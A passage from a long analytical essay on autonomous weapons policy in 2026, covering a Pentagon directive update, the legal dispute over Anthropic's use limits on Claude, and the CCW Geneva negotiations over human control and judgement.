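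A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, including shorter testing and less room for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less worried. He thought an update made sense because the technology was changing quickly, and he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he said it all depended on the update's content.

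That content is still unknown. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 text in mid-August, and nobody had reported a replacement by early December, three months after the deadline. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new rules may never become public.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread the use of drones and other robotic systems throughout the armed forces. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin initial operations by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A full command needs authorisation from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For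 Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support there as doubtful.

Cheap drones could reduce the danger to American troops, and putting one headquarters in charge might make training and testing more consistent. The current directive would bind the command's leader, who would need specific approval to use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. But a command whose success depends on fielding weapons quickly will have reason to press for fast reviews, so the officials who conduct them need enough independence to refuse.

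### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred using the models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

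On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised these actions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and called the government's record justifying them "slim".

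Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws, so there were two cases. Anthropic won the first on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for criticising the government's views on AI. It lost the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

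Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might change the model's design so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position, while Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed.

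The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026) recorded it as still open in November in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court had to decide whether AI is ready to control weapons, or whether a company has the moral standing to withhold its AI from that use.

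### May a supplier set limits?

One argument for the supplier is that if engineers can share the blame for deaths they could foresee, they must also be free to refuse to contribute to them. A supplier may know about weaknesses in its model that a buyer hasn't found. If Anthropic had sold Claude for use in autonomous weapons while believing it too unreliable, the families of people killed by Claude's mistakes would have had good reason to blame the company.

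The main objection is democratic, because a company that decides which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out has taken over part of the government's job, and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier providing an essential system and then reserving control over how the armed forces may lawfully use it.

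Limits on a model's use are less dangerous when both sides know them in advance. Suppose a navy uses a model to sort incoming missiles from other objects. If the contract rules out this use, the navy can buy a different system before anyone is in danger. If the supplier quietly changes the model and it stops working during an attack, sailors may die because of a restriction their captain didn't know about. It would be unfair to hold the captain responsible for that failure, and the supplier would deserve much of the blame. This is a good reason for the June memorandum to forbid companies from disabling or materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.

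This reason doesn't justify punishing a company for insisting on written terms. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, and Nguyen and Horowitz interpret this as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use. A government may decline to buy on those terms, but banning defence contractors from unrelated business with the company does nothing more to keep a weapon working.

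Amodei's two reasons also deserve different weight. A developer has special knowledge of how reliable its model is, but the Pentagon can test that claim, and it might not hold for a better model. On whether a human must always make the final decision to kill, the developer has no special authority. It may act on its own moral views when deciding what to sell, but it can't decide the question for the country.

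A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. If no other company could provide a comparable model, the refusal would protect more people but come closer to a private veto over national policy. Anthropic's limit on weapons covered only one kind of delegation, so it didn't stop the Pentagon from using the company's tools in operations against Iran.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits, and Horowitz also wants legislation that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also extend the standard to software such as Maven, by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the directive,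 the bill doesn't define those levels.

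## The Geneva text of 2026

The American directive binds only one US government department. Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and many of them want a standard that applies to everyone. In September 2026 they agreed in a text that complying with the law of war when using these weapons requires control and human judgement. They also removed a request for "due regard for ethical considerations". In November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but they still haven't decided whether it will be binding.

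### A treaty that runs on consensus

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols set detailed rules for particular kinds of weapon, such as a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold an informal meeting of experts. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the treaty's members, later took over the work.

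The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. But the rule keeps the states that build the weapons in the negotiations. Singapore argued at a September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without them, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Opponents of anti-personnel mines agreed a ban outside the CCW in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

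In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. One says that people must remain responsible for decisions about autonomous weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another says that human-machine interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and that it should ensure the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction is needed depends on the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon as a whole. The principle doesn't specify what a person has to know or decide, so a training course, a clear display and a commander's decision to launch could each count as interaction.

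Four years later the members told the Group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a single "rolling text".

### What the December draft asked of people

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, records provisional consensus, on the understanding that no part was agreed until the whole text was. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the description of the targets.

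The draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the weapons' use and effects within the law. It says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own, and should use it only against military objects. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the attack. This measure addresses Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning in use.

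Several other measures correspond to failures in earlier cases. Under the draft, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", test the weapons in realistic simulations and train people to know what the weapons can't do. They should also prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked most of these safeguards. But the draft sets no minimum decision time and no test of whether an interface helps people catch mistakes.

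The measure on deactivation is also weaker than it looks. It says that people should be able to switch the weapon off in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon should destroy or disable itself, so either is enough. A drone with no radio link could comply with the American directive, and it could comply with this measure too by blowing itself up at the end of its search. The text covers only weapons, so it wouldn't apply to Lavender or Maven.

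"Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American term "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that the chair knew this in 2025, when he asked states whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control before the weapon selected its target. The states answered him in the last week of the talks.

### Control before judgement

The Group's final session began on 31 August 2026. Much of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, was about whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel wanted the second version because it thought the first could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously, when they might instead exercise judgement in designing it or planning the mission. Britain pointed out that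 human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses.

Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is called human, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. People set the area, the duration and the target profile, so control is as human as judgement. Sri Lanka wanted judgement to come first so that control would serve moral and legal reasoning rather than become technical oversight. Belgium pointed out that "human judgement and control" was already a retreat from "meaningful human control", the wording it had originally wanted.

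The Group adopted "control and human judgment". Describing the adopted report at a meeting the following week, Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Since every version required human judgement, the new word order probably matters less than when people have to exercise that judgement.

Suppose Major Lind studies fresh images of her valley, concludes that there are no civilians in it and sends her drone to hunt tanks there for two hours. Forty minutes later, families fleeing a nearby village drive into the valley on tractors. During the week, the chair proposed wording under which people could exercise control indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Lind has done that. Pakistan warned that such a determination could become "a substitute for the control rather than the reason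 for it". It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Lind took care, but if she can't communicate with the drone, she lacks the capacity to act on what she learns about the families.

Norway argued that a decision before launch isn't always enough, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. It backed an Irish proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds, and Finland said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway answered that people must be able to act on a judgement at the moment the law requires one, and that it wasn't asking for constant control.

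Norway's reading fits both cases. A ship's crew might need no new judgement in the seconds before a missile arrives, while Lind would need either a working link or a much shorter search. The United States suggested measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack "to the extent feasible". This qualifier is fair to an army whose link the enemy has jammed, but an army that had bought drones without links could also use it to claim that recalling them was never feasible.

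Lind's case also shows why several states wanted a cap on the number of engagements, which the chair had deleted from the text. Suppose she expects to find three tanks and the drone carries eight missiles. If the drone needs human approval to continue after three attacks, it can destroy at most three tractors by mistake before someone checks. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway and Nigeria wanted the cap restored as a practical safeguard.

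Belgium raised a further problem with a rule that "a human" must authorise substantial changes to the mission. The drone might send its request to someone working for the manufacturer, who would know nothing about the valley. Belgium therefore wanted the authorisation to come from a person operating the weapon.

### What disappeared

The Group formally adopted its report on Friday 4 September, though it had stopped the clock and finished early on Saturday. The final definition covers any weapon that "is capable of" selecting and attacking targets by itself. The chair explained, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that the weapon's intended purpose and main function don't matter, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition by calling its product a reconnaissance drone.

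He also explained that people haven't chosen a "specific group of targets" if they only name a class of objects and leave the weapon to pick among them. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

The table follows some other provisions through the drafts. The middle column covers texts from June to early September 2026.

| Provision | December 2025 | Mid-2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
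| Due regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No | Yes | No |
| A ban on use when effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Yes | Yes | No |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability stays with people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

States added the words on predictability, reliability and traceability in 2026 and removed them within months. Brazil said the words had been in all the previous versions, but the December draft doesn't contain them. The July draft also included a call for explainability.

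Predictability and reliability help a commander know what the weapon she launches will do. Traceability lets investigators follow an attack back to the people behind it, and explainability lets someone say why the software mistook a tractor for a tank. Without traceability and explainability, the farmer's family in Lind's earlier case might get compensation without learning who was behind the attack or why it happened.

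The report kept a weaker version of one idea. According to the chair, it requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. He had explained on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that ensuring anyone understands something is difficult, so the text would only ensure that it "can be understood". Unlike the tracing condition, this phrase doesn't require the person who can understand the weapon to answer for what it does.

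Human Rights Watch also complains that the report replaces a reference to international law as a whole with one to humanitarian law only. The chair and Brazil described the new scope as international law "applicable in armed conflict". Norway thought similar wording would include human rights law as far as it applies in war, so the change may narrow the scope less than it appears to. The new wording still leaves out police and border guards in peacetime.

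### Who wanted the cuts

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The most detailed account is a Washington Post investigation, summarised by the Indian news agency IANS. The Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about 10 legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and the provision on ethics. The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper.

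The public record fits this account but adds to the list of delegations that may have been responsible. Austria said that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming the delegations. A rule on changing mission parameters was apparently still in the draft on Friday evening, because Türkiye entered a reservation about it before the final closed session. Norway reported the next week that the requirement for human authorisation had been removed.

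Russia and the United States may well have settled the matter on the last night, but other states also wanted a narrower text and had openly asked for some of the same cuts earlier in the week. Israel wanted to drop the part of a sentence that mentioned ethics, because it found the mix of legal assessment, ethics and chain of command confusing. China proposed deleting the end of the same sentence, which included the ethical phrase in the December version, arguing that countries understand legal obligations differently and can't have a uniform standard. The United Arab Emirates could accept a mention of ethics only if nobody could read it as creating new legal duties. The United States offered a replacement about estimating civilian harm that didn't mention ethics.

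The Post also reported the removal of a rule requiring people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft has no such rule. It calls for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, but a commander might make that assessment before the weapon has found a target.

### The case for going further

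The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban that the drafts had never contained. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC cites the difficulty of recognising protected people. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals could obtain and modify them.

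This ban would protect Emil, the sentry on the riverbank, from the drone that killed him. It wouldn't protect him if he were driving a tank, since the profile would then describe the tank. The ICRC's practical reasons explain this difference fairly well, because a tank is easier to identify than a fighter and police rarely need to destroy tanks. The argument from dignity explains it less well, since in either case nobody would have considered Emil before the attack.

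For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC wanted to restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, warships and radars. These stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters by the time a drone finds it. The rule would prevent machines from choosing many useful targets, such as lorries and occupied buildings, but an army could still attack them if a person chose the target.

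By September, 76 states had said they wanted to start negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. Austria feared that countries would otherwise develop their own interpretations and weaken the law, and New Zealand thought a binding instrument would set common standards and last longer. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, argues that responsibility and accountability mean something only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. The ICRC's delegate told the September meeting that the Group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

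### The case against new rules

Russia says that existing law covers these weapons and that it has seen no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. It calls human control important, but wants each state to decide on "specific forms and methods". This position is coherent if states can be trusted to control themselves. If Ukraine's evidence is right, the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests that the methods Russia has chosen may permit such attacks.

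The United States wants the text to state existing law accurately, partly because countries belong to different treaties. It considers a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects and measures to limit civilian harm always necessary. In places it asked for stronger language. When the draft said that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, the American delegate objected that the law requires them to do so. But he opposed a general requirement to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits.

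India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that countries face different threats. That is a reasonable concern for a state that may have to stop fast missiles, but a less persuasive objection to limits on a drone that searches a town for hours.

Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording its own interpretation of the text. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that "must" only reflects duties each state already has. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so under its interpretation the text may require less of Türkiye than of Norway. It also said the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Australia likewise sees control and judgement as a means of complying with humanitarian law, not as a separate obligation.

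If Türkiye is right, the text describes existing law without adding to it. A shared description is still useful, because a government that has accepted it will find it harder to blame a machine for a massacre. But the text wouldn't stop a government from building any weapon it already considered lawful.

### Does obeying the law cover the moral duties?

States that opposed the phrase about ethics could argue that humanitarian law already contains the ethics that matter. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions exist because killing civilians is wrong, and deciding whether harm is "excessive" requires a moral judgement. Lawyers can also apply these rules, whereas governments might never agree on what "ethical considerations" require.

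The law does cover a great deal. If Norway is right about constant care, Lind may break the law by sending out a drone that she can't recall when the families arrive. The ICRC told the Group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not to control the weapon itself directly. A weapon whose effects nobody can predict fails that test, even though the text no longer contains the word "predictability". If the planners of the Minab strike had done everything feasible to verify their target, as the law requires, the pupils would probably be alive.

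The report may also keep an older reference to morality, the Martens Clause, which the December draft repeats. Armenia welcomed the clause during the final week, and Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway didn't mention it when they listed what the Group had cut. If it does remain, ethics would still be in the text, but only through a clause whose legal force is disputed.

Some moral duties are harder to find in the law. The law allowed the drone to kill Emil, so if he was owed a decision by someone able to spare him, that duty comes from outside the law. Nor does the law set a point at which a commander has ordered too many lawful strikes. It obliges states to investigate possible violations, but a family whose father died in a lawful attack may have no right to learn why the software selected him. Little of it applies directly to an engineer who designs a misleading screen, and according to Human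 Rights Watch, the adopted report dropped its references to design and development.

The ethical phrase would have done little to fill these gaps. It was one item in a list of things states "should" do, and "due regard" requires someone to consider a matter without dictating the answer. A commander could have considered Emil's position for a minute and still sent the drone. But a duty to consider the question gives staff a reason to raise it and investigators a reason to ask what was said. An army could have met this duty with little effort, which makes it hard to see what was so dangerous about keeping the phrase.

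The strongest argument against referring to ethics is that vague words in an agreed text can later acquire legal force, as the United Arab Emirates feared. The drafters could have addressed this concern by stating that the reference created no new legal obligation. The Group included a similar caveat when it recommended its elements without prejudice to the result of future discussions.

### Two more years

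The CCW's members held their five-yearly Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee, which can pass resolutions by majority.

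A majority in Geneva was not enough to start formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked them. Костенко, relaying The Guardian, adds that Russia dragged out the talks, that the United States didn't support binding rules either, and that Ukraine was among the countries that backed or would accept a protocol. Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets, so a country can evidently want such weapons in a war and still accept limits on them.

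Early on 21 November the members settled for a two-year mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Swiss ambassador who presided was also pleased. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the campaigner Beatrice Fihn said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

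Nakamitsu has a point, because the new mandate is for an instrument itself, not just elements of a possible one. Brazil and Ireland had said in September that merely renewing the old mandate would be unacceptable, and they avoided that. But the Group will still need consensus, so the states that removed "predictable" and "reliable" from a non-binding report can keep those words out of the next text, and any of them can insist in 2028 that it remain voluntary. Meanwhile, armies will keep buying and testing the weapons, and each new model in service gives its owner another reason to resist a rule against it.
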